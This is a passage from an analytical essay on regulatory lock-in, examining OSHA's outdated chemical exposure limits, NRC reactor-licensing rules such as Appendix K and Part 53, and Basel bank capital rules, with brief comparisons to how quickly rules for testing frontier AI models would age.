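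Setting limits one substance at a time was slow. Before 1989, OSHA had issued only 24 standards for particular substances and three general health standards, according to ELR's *AFL-CIO v. OSHA* (1992), a law reporter's summary. In 1989 it therefore set limits for 428 substances in a single rule, tightening 212 existing limits and adding 164 new ones after a survey of 5,700 firms and a review of more than 2,000 studies. OSHA estimated that compliance would prevent an average of 683 deaths a year.

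Industry groups and trade unions sued. Some companies objected to the generic analysis, while the unions thought several limits were too weak. They challenged only 23 of the 428 limits, but in 1992 a federal appeals court struck down all 428. The court held that OSHA had to explain the risk from each substance, justify its safety margins and show that each affected industry could comply. OSHA stopped enforcing the new limits on 23 March 1993 (OSHA, *Air Contaminants*, 1993) and went back to the old ones.

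The 1971 limits had never passed such a test. OSHA needed strong evidence to replace a limit but none to keep it, so the law protected the old limits even when the science behind them was weak.

In 1995 OSHA tried again with a shorter list. It picked 60 substances, narrowed them to 20 and then to seven, and studied those seven for several years, but issued no rule. In 2015, 95% of the limits still dated from 1971, according to a trade magazine report, ISHN's *OSHA* (2015). OSHA describes many of them as "outdated and inadequate".

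### The limit for carbon disulfide

OSHA's *Permissible Exposure Limits* compares the legal limits with newer ones, as of 2021. For carbon disulfide, a toxic solvent used to make rayon, the federal limit is 20 ppm, but the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the federal research body that advises OSHA, recommends 1 ppm. A worker can therefore legally breathe 15 ppm all day, which is 15 times the recommended level.

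ACGIH sets its recommended limits without considering cost, which may be the only reason some are stricter than the law. California offers a fairer comparison because it enforces its own limits and has to consider whether employers can meet them. Its limit for carbon disulfide is also 1 ppm, which suggests that the federal limit is outdated. Some other old federal limits are less outdated. For hydrogen fluoride, NIOSH recommends the same 3 ppm as the federal limit, although California's limit is lower.

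The federal limit is a minimum, and many large companies have adopted stricter limits of their own. OSHA dropped its 1990s plans partly because exposure to carbon disulfide had already fallen substantially and industry had voluntarily controlled some of the other hazards. The stricter 1989 limits may have caused part of that fall before the court struck them down.

Employers also responded to diacetyl, a butter flavouring, without a specific limit on exposure. After investigators linked it to severe lung disease in microwave popcorn factories, manufacturers improved ventilation, used less of it or substituted other ingredients. They acted quickly because the danger had become obvious. Employers have much less reason to hurry when a chemical causes cancer that appears decades after exposure.

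OSHA's estimate of 683 preventable deaths a year implies that many employers were not voluntarily meeting the 1989 limits. Lawful exposure to a chemical can still carry a high risk. The federal limit for trichloroethylene, a solvent that causes cancer, is 100 ppm, and California's was 25 ppm in 2021. In November 2026 a California board proposed a much lower limit, which it says would cut workers' lifetime cancer risk from 106 cases per 1,000 to one (Occupational Health & Safety, *California Proposes Much Lower Worker Exposure Limit for Cancer-Causing TCE*, 2026).

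OSHA could in theory enforce stricter limits through its general duty clause, which requires employers to remove recognised serious hazards even where no specific standard exists. But when the agency published the stricter limits beside its own, its head, David Michaels, called the comparison "enforcement neutral". ISHN's *The truth that sickens and kills* reports that inspectors would go on applying the old limits, and that Michaels did not expect them to use the general duty clause very often to enforce the newer ones. An employer who meets an old limit is therefore unlikely to be penalised, even where OSHA advises a lower one.

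The old limits didn't make employers reduce exposure any further, but there is little sign that they stopped employers from doing so. There is also little reason to think workers would have been safer with no limits at all, since employers could then have lawfully exposed them to even more. Workers went without the added protection of an updated limit.

### Why OSHA takes so long

*Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, covers the 58 significant standards that OSHA completed between 1981 and 2010. They took an average of 93 months (seven years and nine months) from the first public sign of work to the final rule. About 39 of those months came after OSHA published its proposal. The fastest standard took 15 months, and the slowest, on scaffolds in construction, took about 19 years.

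The average leaves out standards that OSHA had not finished, so it probably understates the delay. OSHA had worked on silica since 1997 and beryllium since 2000, and neither rule was ready when GAO reported. OSHA issued the new beryllium limits in January 2017.

Officials and outside experts gave GAO three main reasons:

- **Procedure.** Since 1980, laws and presidential orders have added required analyses and consultations. A panel of small businesses adds about eight months, and the White House budget office has to approve any industry survey, which takes at least a year to prepare and clear.
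- **Changing priorities.** The head of OSHA typically stays for about three years, and each new one tends to rearrange the agenda.
- **Demanding courts.** Judges hold OSHA to a stricter standard of evidence than most agencies. It has to show that each industry can comply, but its researchers usually need an employer's permission to visit a workplace.

Writing rules quickly also carries risks. OSHA finished the 1989 update in 15 months, but the court struck it down. OSHA also completed a rule on ergonomics, meant to prevent injuries from strain and repetitive work, only a year after proposing it. Nearly 50 full-time staff in its standards office worked on that rule, compared with about five for a typical rule, and other projects got less attention. Congress then cancelled the ergonomics rule.

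But some rules that OSHA made quickly have lasted. It revised its standard for ethylene oxide, a toxic gas, in less than two years, and its standard on infections carried by blood in 2.3 years. Deadlines seem to speed up the process. Congress or a court set a timetable for nine of the 58 standards, and these took an average of 55 months, about half as long as the others. Deadlines may not explain the whole difference, because Congress also excused at least three of the nine from some of the usual steps.

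### Is all rulemaking this slow?

Many American legal scholars believe that procedural requirements have slowed, or "ossified", rulemaking across the government. Yackee and Yackee (2012), in *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, tested this on 2,718 final rules that the Department of the Interior issued between 1950 and 1990. Up to 1975, the department finished about 90% of its rules within a year of proposing them. From 1976 to 1990, it finished only 65% within a year and took about two years to reach 90%. Rulemaking had slowed, but only 17 rules took five years or more. The department also issued over 50% more rules a year than before and completed about the same share of its proposals.

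Some of the added time may have been well spent. The average final rule at the National Park Service, one of the department's agencies, grew from 849 words to 4,014, partly because officials now had to answer public comments.

An earlier study by the same researchers, Yackee and Yackee's *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (2010), covered the whole federal government. It found that procedural requirements might even speed rules up, though they could slow proposals that had already taken a long time. According to The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012), the study analysed 14,495 rules and estimated that agencies finished most of them well within two years. Rules that the White House reviewed tended to move faster than others, perhaps because agencies gave them more attention.

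Pierce (2012), in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, objected that the Interior study measured time only from the publication of a proposal, when officials may already have worked on the rule for years. Pierce cites a study of 90 Environmental Protection Agency rules that took an average of four years before the proposal and a year and a half after it. The Interior sample also included thousands of minor rules, whereas Pierce thinks ossification affects only the hundred or so high-stakes rules a year. Pierce concedes that nobody had systematically studied a large sample of those.

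GAO's figures suggest that both sides are partly right. OSHA spent an average of about 54 months on a standard before proposing it, time that the Interior study would have missed. But the remaining 39 months are also far longer than was usual at Interior, so OSHA is slow by either measure. Yackee and Yackee acknowledge that they also cannot count the rules an agency is afraid to propose. This matters for OSHA, whose officials told GAO that the 1992 ruling had discouraged them from combining many standards in one rule.

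Congress could give an AI regulator easier procedures than OSHA's. Expensive lawyers would probably still contest a binding rule on how to test frontier models, and its timetable would then be closer to that of Pierce's contested rules than to that of a typical Park Service rule.

### How old a rule's text becomes

A simple calculation turns these delays into an average age. Suppose that drafters settle on the best practice of the day when they begin, take D years to finish, and bring a revised text into force every R years. The practice in the text is D years old on the day the rule takes effect and D + R years old just before its replacement does. Its average age while in force is halfway between:

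average age = D + R/2

Dividing this time by the useful life of a method gives the number of generations the rule is behind current practice. In the previous section, tests of dangerous capabilities gave clear answers for about five months to a year. The table uses one year and adds a method that lasts ten years for comparison.

| Rule | D (years) | R (years) | Average age (years) | Generations behind, one-year method | Generations behind, ten-year method |
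|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSHA's 1971 limits, up to 2026 | 3 | 55 | 30.5 | 30.5 | 3.1 |
| OSHA's average pace, with constant revision | 7.75 | 7.75 | 11.6 | 11.6 | 1.2 |
| A law with a two-year review cycle | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.2 |
| A company framework | 0.25 | 1.2 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.09 |

The first row counts from the 1968 list and excludes the 1989 limits, which were in force only briefly. The second favors OSHA because it assumes the agency started each revision on the day it finished the last. The drafting times in the last two rows are assumptions. The revision interval for the company framework is the average time between Anthropic's two full rewrites, since its smaller edits mostly left the methods unchanged.

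If a test lasts only five months, even the company framework is about two generations behind, and the law with a two-year cycle is nearly five behind. Either would be current enough for a method that lasts ten years. A review clause has a limited effect if drafting stays slow. Shortening the interval between revisions by a year reduces the text's average age by six months, half the reduction from shortening drafting by a year.

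These figures measure how old a rule's text is, not how much harm it does. OSHA's limit for carbon disulfide has lasted decades longer than Anthropic's three-month testing schedule did, but the schedule, not the limit, took time away from better methods.

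## Nuclear reactor licensing in the United States

OSHA's limits set a number and let employers choose how to meet it. American reactor rules also prescribed the calculation a company must use to show that its plant is safe. The Atomic Energy Commission issued the clearest example in January 1974, a year before the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over its licensing work. Much of that rule is still in force.

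### A calculation written into law

The 1974 rule deals with loss-of-coolant accidents, in which a pipe breaks and the water that cools the reactor escapes. The chain reaction stops, but radioactive material in the fuel keeps producing heat, known as decay heat, so an emergency system has to pump in replacement water. If the water arrives too slowly, the cladding (the thin zirconium-alloy tubes that hold the fuel) overheats, reacts with steam and turns brittle.

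Nobody can test emergency cooling by breaking the main pipe of a working plant, so the operator has to predict the result. The current rule, *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors* in the government's online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), caps the calculated cladding temperature at 2,200 °F (about 1,200 °C) and the calculated oxidation at 17% of the cladding's thickness. These limits are performance-based, but they apply to calculated results, and until 1988 operators had to use the calculation method in an annex called Appendix K.

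NRC's *Decay Heat Changes to 50.46 and Appendix K*, a staff paper from about 2002, counts about 40 required or acceptable features in Appendix K. According to eCFR's *Appendix K to Part 50—ECCS Evaluation Models*, operators who use the appendix must set decay heat at 1.2 times the values in a draft standard from October 1971. They must calculate the reaction between metal and steam with an equation published in 1962, and the escape of water and steam through the break with a model published in 1965. For one kind of heat transfer, they may use a formula from testimony that the manufacturer Westinghouse gave at a 1972 hearing.

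The drafters chose these cautious methods because they had little data. For the factor of 1.2, they started from a table in the 1971 draft that listed uncertainties by time since shutdown. They took the largest upward uncertainty for roughly the first four months, 20%, and applied it at every moment. They also assumed that the reactor had been running forever, which maximises the stock of radioactive material. The staff paper notes that specialists had recognised since 1973 that this margin exceeded the real uncertainty, so this part of the text was already outdated when it took effect.

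### What later research showed

Government and industry programmes that began in 1974 produced much better measurements, and new decay heat standards followed in 1979 and 1994. NRC staff compared the Appendix K figures with the 1994 standard and with a detailed computer simulation of a typical fuel assembly. The table gives decay heat as a share of the reactor's full power.

| Time since shutdown | Appendix K | 1994 standard with a safety margin | Detailed simulation |
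|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 7.9% | 6.9% | 5.6% |
| 100 seconds | 4.3% | 3.6% | 3.0% |
| 1,000 seconds | 2.5% | 2.2% | 1.9% |
| 10,000 seconds | 1.3% | 1.2% | 1.0% |

At these four times, the heat calculated under Appendix K is 33% to 43% higher than the simulated heat. In a reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat, the emergency system would have to remove about 130 megawatts after 100 seconds under Appendix K, compared with about 91 megawatts in the simulation.

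The staff recommended moving Appendix K to the 1994 standard, although it is somewhat more complicated to use. The old standard is in effect a single curve, whereas a user of the new one must choose values for the fuel's history and composition, and the staff found that those choices mattered more than the stated uncertainty. They proposed fixing most of the choices in advance so that reviewers would not have to argue over each one. In August 2026, Appendix K still required the 1971 draft.

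### The 1988 alternative

The NRC had by then given operators an alternative to the annex's methods. In its Federal Register notice (1988), it explained that research had shown that the prescribed methods were "highly conservative" and that real cladding temperatures would be much lower than calculated. The amended rule lets an operator use a realistic model instead if it compares the model with experiments, estimates the uncertainty and shows a high probability of staying within the limits. The NRC did not prescribe how to estimate the uncertainty.

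The old method limited the power of some reactors, and the NRC estimated that a 5% increase would be worth between $18 million and $127 million to a plant over time. The method could also reduce safety. A less conservative calculation would let designers arrange the fuel so that fewer neutrons struck and weakened the wall of the reactor vessel. The NRC added that operators might be able to give emergency diesel generators more time to start. But it acknowledged that some plants might reduce their emergency cooling equipment, and judged that the net effect would vary by plant. Since a large pipe break is very unlikely, the choice of method made little difference to public risk.

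For fourteen years, then, operators had almost no alternative to Appendix K. From 1983 the NRC accepted more realistic models if the operator also showed that they complied with Appendix K, and by 1988 this had helped most plants built by General Electric. Appendix K became optional in 1988, but the NRC let operators keep using it indefinitely, as 17 of the 21 commenters on the question had asked. The NRC expected only three or four new models, because many plants had nothing to gain from the extra analysis. Operators kept the old method because they had already paid for it and it was good enough, so its survival after 1988 is weak evidence of lock-in.

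A 1988 NRC decision shows why officials hesitate to update a single part of an old method. Research had found that the Dougall-Rohsenow heat transfer formula, listed in Appendix K, could overstate cooling, a dangerous error. The NRC removed the formula from the list but let existing models keep it because their other margins more than offset the error. If an operator changed its model in a way that cut the calculated temperature by 50 °F or more, it could no longer use the formula where it overstated cooling. Correcting only the model's cautious errors would have removed the margin that offset the formula's error, making the whole calculation less safe.

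The NRC did make small fixes to its rules. Appendix K originally required operators to assume the reactor was running at 102% of its licensed power, to allow for measurement error. The NRC's *Emergency Core Cooling System Evaluation Models* (2000) let them assume a lower power level if they could show their instruments were more accurate.

### Rules written for particular alloys

The cladding rule had a simpler defect, which was that it applied only to fuel in tubes of Zircaloy, the alloy in use in 1974. In 1988 three commenters asked the NRC to cover other zirconium alloys, but the agency deferred the question to a separate rulemaking. It added one brand, ZIRLO, in 1992, and in July 2026 the text still read "zircaloy or ZIRLO".

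Manufacturers have since developed alloys that corrode less, such as M5. Plants use them, but an operator must first apply for an exemption, a formal decision that special circumstances justify departing from the rule. The NRC has routinely granted these exemptions, so the old wording has added paperwork and delayed better cladding but has not prevented plants from using it.

The 17% limit on oxidation is a more serious case because it was too lax for some fuel, whereas the outdated decay heat figure was too strict. Later tests showed that cladding absorbs hydrogen over years of operation, which can leave it brittle after an accident even if oxidation stays below the limit. The NRC checked the operating plants and found that they had enough margin in practice. In 2014 it proposed new criteria that would have accounted for hydrogen and covered zirconium alloys in general, but it never made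 them final, so the 17% limit stayed in place.

### Two ways to regulate fire

In March 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and set fire to foam around electrical cables. The fire burned for about seven hours and damaged more than 1,600 cables. It disabled much of one reactor's emergency cooling equipment because cables for main and backup systems ran close together.

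The NRC's answer, which it issued in 1980 as Appendix R, was highly specific. Where cables for both a main and a backup system ran through the same area, an older plant generally had three options:

- a barrier that could withstand fire for three hours
- 20 feet of separation with nothing combustible in between, plus detectors and automatic suppression
- a one-hour barrier, plus detectors and automatic suppression

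Many plants had already installed their cables and could not easily meet any of these, so the NRC granted hundreds of exemptions. Plants also installed a barrier material called Thermo-Lag, which failed fire tests around 1990. The required performance was sound but the product did not meet it, so the failure had nothing to do with the age of the rule.

Since 2004, operators have been able to choose NFPA 805, a National Fire Protection Association standard that relies on a plant's own analysis of fire risk. They identify which fires could lead to core damage and concentrate protection against those fires. Nearly half of American reactors switched. The first, Shearon Harris in North Carolina, announced in 2005 that it intended to switch and received approval in 2010. To switch, operators had to trace cables, model fires room by room and in some cases add equipment when the analysis exposed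 a weakness. Operators that had already paid for their barriers and exemptions often had little reason to do this work.

Applying the optional standard revealed risks that a fixed-distance rule could not, but adopting it was slow and demanding. As with the 1988 cooling rule, removing the legal obstacle did not lead every plant to change.

### Why water-cooled rules fit other reactors badly

Nearly all of these rules assume a large light-water reactor, which uses ordinary water as its coolant. Every American commercial plant now operating is of this type. Developers also want to build very small reactors and reactors cooled by gas, liquid metal or molten salt. Some of these designs cannot have the accident that Appendix K describes because they contain no pressurised water to lose.

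A developer of such a reactor must work out which rules apply and request exemptions from those that do not. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* gives examples of rules that fit these reactors poorly. Designers must analyse the ejection or drop of a control rod, even if a different fault is the greater danger in their reactor. The siting criteria and the formula for decommissioning funds were developed for large plants. Most of the rule on what an application must contain dates from 1968. An NRC official quoted in Nuclear News' *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* calls regulation by exemption "inherently inefficient".

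The same rules can also require too little. *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), by the NRC's independent expert advisers, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, points out that requirements on events such as a total loss of power came from experience with water-cooled plants. A reactor with unfamiliar coolant chemistry may fail in ways that nobody considered when the rules were written, so a developer could comply with every rule and still leave a serious hazard unexamined.

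### Part 53 and the 2025 order

Congress told the NRC in 2019 to write a framework for any type of reactor, according to Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026). The framework, Part 53, took effect on 29 April 2026, as Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors* reports. The process took seven years, which is close to OSHA's average for a major standard.

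Part 53 lets designers use risk analysis to work out many of their own safety requirements. According to Nuclear Engineering International (2026), it is the first new licensing framework since 1989, and this flexibility should spare designers from needing numerous exemptions. Part 53 is optional, and the older routes remain open (Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors*, 2026). The NRC estimates net savings of $152 million to $203 million, depending on the discount rate (PolicyRisk's *NRC Speeds Up Approval for Sci-Fi Nuclear Reactors*). No plant has yet gone from application to operation under Part 53, so its effect on speed and safety is unknown.

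In May 2025 President Trump issued Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to carry out a "wholesale revision" of its regulations. The table shows the status of Part 53 and the changes that followed the order as of early December 2026.

| Change | Status |
|---|---|
| Part 53 | In force since 29 April |
| Use of test data from reactors that the Energy or War Department has authorised | In force since 25 November |
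| Shorter hearings when someone contests a licence | Final rule announced 30 October |
| Narrower reviews by the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards | Direct final rule announced 12 November |
| Licensing of microreactors | Proposed in April |
| Main rewrite of reactor licensing | Proposed in July |
| Radiation protection | Proposed in July |
| Further overhaul of reactor rules | Proposed in September |

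Political pressure clearly shortened the procedure. The NRC proposed the rule on test data on 2 April and announced the final version on 22 October, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). The main rewrite is expected later. NRC's *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026) scheduled the final text for 23 November, but in July Chairman Ho Nieh expected the commission to review it around the end of the year or early in 2027.

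The proposed rewrite runs to 553 pages and could save the NRC and industry up to $1.86 billion, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026). Two of its 17 measures bear directly on lock-in. One would let applicants propose alternatives to fixed numerical criteria without an exemption. The other would make it easier to change the methods described in a plant's safety report. At present, an operator may need a licence amendment to use a more accurate method, according to Power Magazine. Under the proposal, the NRC could approve an operator's process for checking its models and then let the operator change many of them without further approval. The NRC would also revisit the emergency cooling criteria as part of a project on advanced fuels that it began in 2020.

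Draft guidance would replace some of the old numbers with new ones. The most cautious analysis would apply to accidents whose initiating event has a frequency of at least one in 10,000 per reactor each year. For frequencies between that and one in a million, designers could use realistic assumptions, and they would generally not have to evaluate anything rarer. The NRC can revise guidance more easily than a regulation, so the new numbers should be less likely to last half a century.

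The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards supports the rewrite "at a high level" but warns that its breadth and speed could produce contradictions. It found, for instance, that the new definition of a design basis event conflicts with one that advanced reactor developers already use. It also found the siting guidance unclear on sudden surges of power, which in some microreactors could do more harm than a loss of cooling. The committee also fears that the drive to remove prescriptive rules could introduce new safety vulnerabilities.

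Four months later the NRC announced that it would focus the committee's reviews on novel and safety-significant issues. The committee's chairman welcomed the change in Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026), and it may well be a better use of experts' time. But it also means fewer independent checks while the rules are changing fastest. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a long-standing critic of the industry, has argued that the executive order threatens the NRC's independence and makes a serious accident more likely.

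The radiation proposal moves in the opposite direction from the others. It would drop the broad principle that doses should be "as low as is reasonably achievable" and rely on explicit limits and thresholds. NRC officials say the principle led to open-ended demands at very low doses. According to Holland & Knight (2026), the proposal would also raise some thresholds for public dose and for releases from plants, so it would make the rules looser in places as well as clearer.

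### How much of the cost comes from safety rules

The criticism that nuclear regulation is too rigid rests largely on construction costs, which rose steeply in the United States from the 1970s. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) traces the increase through detailed cost accounts. "Soft" factors such as labour supervision contributed more than half of the rise between 1976 and 1987. The cost of the containment building more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety regulation explained only part of that increase. In recent projects, workers' productivity was as little as a thirteenth of what the industry had expected.

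Those results do not isolate the share caused by regulation. Some of the supervision existed to satisfy quality assurance rules, and some productivity was lost because crews waited while engineers redesigned a half-built plant to meet a new requirement. Safety rules therefore account for more than the cost of the extra concrete and steel, but nobody has shown that they account for most of the total. Changing the rules during construction probably did more damage than leaving old rules in place, which counts against updating rules as the usual remedy for lock-in.

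Experience abroad also suggests other causes. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, found that costs fell over time in South Korea, which built a series of similar reactors derived from American designs. Critics replied that the Korean figures came from the industry and had not been independently audited. Two new reactors at Vogtle in Georgia started up in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late. The builders had begun with an incomplete design, and Westinghouse, the main contractor, went bankrupt. Licensing added some difficulty, and the NRC now concedes that some of the design changes it had to approve there may not have mattered to safety.

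Existing plants became safer during this period. Emergency shutdowns fell from several per reactor each year in the early 1980s to fewer than one by the 2000s. Plants also ran more reliably, producing about 56% of their maximum output in 1980 and around 90% since 2000. No American commercial reactor has suffered a core meltdown since Three Mile Island in 1979, although in 2002 workers at Davis-Besse in Ohio found that acid had eaten most of the way through the reactor vessel's steel lid.

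The safety record of operating plants is not due to NRC rules alone. After Three Mile Island, the operators set up their own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, and they had strong commercial reasons to avoid shutdowns. Still, the record does not support the idea that old, detailed rules made operating plants more dangerous overall. If the rules harmed safety, they did so mainly by discouraging new reactors, and the size of that harm depends on how much coal utilities burned instead.

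### Britain's looser rules

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation sets broad goals and expects the developer to argue, in a safety case, that it has reduced risks as far as is reasonably practicable. If prescriptive rules were the main cause of slow licensing, Britain should license reactors faster than the United States does.

The United States and Britain have both reviewed Westinghouse's AP1000 reactor design. The NRC took just under four years to certify the original version, from 2002 to 2006, and just over four and a half to certify a revised one in 2011. Britain's assessment ran from 2007 to 2017 and took longer than either American review, even excluding the roughly three years when Westinghouse suspended the work. Britain also spent more than five years on the French EPR. Part of the difference may come from the size of the regulator's staff or the quality of the developers' submissions,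 but there is no sign that regulating by goals alone made Britain's decisions quicker.

They did not make construction cheap either. EDF, the French company building two EPRs at Hinkley Point C in Somerset, says that adapting the design to British requirements took 7,000 changes, 35% more steel and 25% more concrete. A government taskforce led by the economist John Fingleton concluded in November 2025 that Britain's system was too complex and too averse to risk. A duty to do whatever is reasonably practicable has no obvious limit, so a cautious regulator can always ask for one more improvement, and a developer that wants its licence will usually agree.

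## Bank capital rules, from fixed risk weights to banks' own models

Britain's broad duties made nuclear regulation demanding. Bank regulators also gave firms more room for judgment, but ended up with weaker requirements. International bank capital rules began in 1988 with five fixed risk weights. Since 2007 they have let large banks calculate much of their capital requirements with their own models.

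### Five weights for every bank

Capital is money that belongs to a bank's shareholders, rather than money the bank has borrowed from depositors and investors. A bank that funds $100 of loans with $92 of deposits and $8 of capital can lose $8 before its depositors are at risk. Banks tend to want less capital than is good for everyone else, because deposit insurance and the prospect of a government rescue shift part of the cost of failure to the public.

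The Basel Committee's *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (1988) set a common minimum for bank capital. The committee's members at the time were central banks and supervisors from twelve rich countries. By the end of 1992, international banks had to hold capital worth at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets, a total that counts each asset in full, in part or not at all.

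| Asset | Weight | Capital per $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Loan to the government of an OECD country (mostly rich democracies) | 0% | $0 |
| Loan to a bank in an OECD country | 20% | $1.60 |
| Home mortgage | 50% | $4 |
| Loan to a private company | 100% | $8 |

The fifth weight, 10%, was an option for some public bodies and government bonds. The committee deliberately kept the list short and conceded that it involved "broad-brush judgements". It preferred weights to a plain ratio of capital to total assets, partly because that ratio would discourage banks from holding safe assets. The weights mainly covered the risk that borrowers would not repay, and the committee left most other risks to national supervisors.

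### How banks worked around the weights

Banks needed $8 of capital for every $100 they lent to a company, whether it was the safest in the country or close to failure. Riskier borrowers paid more interest, so a bank could earn more on the same capital by selling its safe loans and keeping the doubtful ones. This is a simple form of regulatory arbitrage, rearranging a business to reduce a legal requirement without reducing its risk by as much.

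Securitisation gave banks a more powerful way to cut their required capital, as David Jones, an economist at the US Federal Reserve, explained in *Emerging Problems with the Basel Capital Accord* (2000). In an example with invented figures, a bank has $100 million of company loans and expects to lose no more than $3 million on them even in a bad year. Under the 1988 weights it needs $8 million of capital. The bank sells the loans to a separate company, which raises $97 million from outside investors and $3 million from the bank. The bank agrees to take the first losses, so it keeps almost all the realistic risk. American rules at the time required capital equal to the bank's whole stake, so its requirement falls from $8 million to $3 million.

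The bank could do better still by having the separate company make the loans from the start. If the bank merely guaranteed the first $3 million of losses, the rules treated the guarantee like an ordinary loan of that size:

8% × $3 million = $240,000

The capital requirement had fallen by 97%, but the bank would still bear the losses of a bad year. Jones did not think all such deals were harmful, because arbitrage let banks keep making safe loans when the weights required far more capital than the risk justified.

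The text had clearly fallen behind by then, because securitisation and statistical models of credit risk both spread during the 1990s. But it did not stop banks from building better models for their own purposes, and the 8% requirement was only a minimum. The damage arose because a bank with a good model could see exactly which loans the weights required too little capital for, so progress in risk measurement made the old rule easier to exploit. An outdated minimum can therefore do harm even when it neither blocks nor displaces better methods.

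### The formula in Basel II

The committee responded by bringing banks' own models into the law. Ward (2002), in *The Supervisory Approach*, summarised the reasoning behind the change as being that the world is too complex for good rules and that rules become obsolete as it changes. Regulators would therefore rely more on banks' own risk estimates and examine more closely how banks managed risk. Ward criticised this approach five years before it took effect in Germany.

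The committee published the new framework, Basel II, in 2004. A bank could keep fixed weights under a "standard approach" or apply to use internal models. Using models took a lot of work. According to *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021), German banks had to show they had used a model internally for at least three years, get it approved and check it every year. Many banks ran more than 100 models with thousands of parameters.

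The models supply the inputs, but the committee wrote the formula that turns them into a capital requirement. It estimates how many borrowers would default in an extremely bad year, then requires capital for the losses above the average, since interest and reserves should cover the average losses. In the Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005), the formula for company loans amounts to this:

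stressed PD = N[(G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) ÷ √(1 − R)]

K = LGD × (stressed PD − PD) × A

| Term | Meaning | Who sets it |
|---|---|---|
| PD | Probability that the borrower defaults within a year | The bank |
| LGD | Loss given default, the share of the loan the bank loses if the borrower defaults | The committee in the "foundation" version, the bank in the "advanced" one |
| R | How closely the borrower's fortunes follow the economy, from 12% for the riskiest large companies to 24% for the safest | The committee |
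| 0.999 | Severity of the bad year, so that losses should exceed capital about once in a thousand years | The committee |
| G and N | G converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, and N converts it back | Mathematics |
| A | Adjustment for the length of the loan | The committee, using the bank's PD |
| K | Capital as a share of the loan | The result |

Two of these terms have formulas of their own. With M for the length of the loan in years and ln for the natural logarithm:

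R = 0.12 × w + 0.24 × (1 − w), where w = (1 − e^(−50 × PD)) ÷ (1 − e^(−50))

A = (1 + (M − 2.5) × b) ÷ (1 − 1.5 × b), where b = (0.11852 − 0.05478 × ln PD)²

Multiplying K by 12.5 gives the risk weight, because 12.5 × 8% = 100%. Here is the calculation for a loan of two and a half years to a large company, with a loss given default of 45%:

| Step | PD of 1% | PD of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| R | 19.3% | 21.3% |
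| Stressed PD | 14.0% | 9.8% |
| A | 1.26 | 1.33 |
| Capital per $100 | $7.39 | $5.57 |
| Risk weight | 92.3% | 69.6% |

The weights match those in the Basel II annex, which *Illustrative IRB Risk Weights* (2019) reproduces. If the bank halves its estimate, it cuts the capital it needs by about a quarter, or $182 million on a $10 billion portfolio of such loans. The saving is proportionally larger for safe borrowers. For example, cutting the estimate from 0.1% to 0.05% lowers the weight by a third.

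A supervisor would have trouble catching this because defaults, like reactor meltdowns, are too rare for anyone to check a prediction of them quickly. Suppose a bank lends to 200 companies whose true annual default probability is 1%, but reports 0.5%. Its model predicts one default a year when the right number is two. Even if the companies default independently, there is a 40% chance that no more than one will default in a given year, and the low estimate will look correct.

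The committee knew that the estimates would contain errors and chose the once-in-a-thousand-years standard partly to allow for them. That is a sensible margin against honest mistakes, some of which should raise required capital and others lower it, but deberate errors would all lower it.

### What German banks reported

German banks moved their loans to the new system one portfolio at a time, because supervisors could not examine all the models at once. This gave Behn and colleagues an unusually clean test. A company might have loans from two banks, one in a portfolio that supervisors had approved for modelling and the other in a portfolio not yet approved. Both banks had to estimate the company's chance of defaulting within a year, but only the first bank's capital depended on its estimate.

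Banks' estimates of risk were 22% to 29% lower where capital depended on them. The data came from the German central bank's register of large loans, which covered 1,603 banks. Only 45 of them adopted models, but they were the biggest and made about half the loans. These banks charged higher interest on the loans they rated as less risky, even among loans to the same company in the same year, which suggests that they knew the loans were riskier than their models estimated.

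Between 2008 and 2012, actual defaults also exceeded the banks' estimates, most of all where a low estimate saved the most capital:

| Reported default probability | Capital per €100, from reported estimates | Capital per €100, from actual defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Over 1.1% | €13.50 | €14.30 |

The banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital for the unsecured part of these loans, an increase of 76% over what the rules required.

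Some of this may be unintentional. The bank whose model is most optimistic about a company will tend to offer it the best terms and win its business, so the loans on a bank's books may be the ones whose risk its model underestimated. Behn and colleagues accept that this may have contributed, but they think the interest rates suggest the banks knew the loans were riskier than their models estimated. They also found that risk estimates for existing borrowers did not drop when a portfolio switched to the new system. The errors were concentrated in new loans, for which supervisors had no earlier estimate to compare.

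Rigid supervision does not seem to explain the banks' poor risk estimates. Supervisors did make banks stick to approved models and became suspicious if loan officers overruled the models too often, while the officers could change an interest rate as soon as they heard bad news. But if rigidity had been the problem, banks with more discretion should have produced better estimates. Instead, banks using the advanced version of the rules, which also let them estimate the loss given default, had lower risk weights and higher losses than banks using the foundation version. This comparison rests on averages, because the sample was too small to confirm it with full statistical controls, and default probabilities alone showed no such clear pattern.

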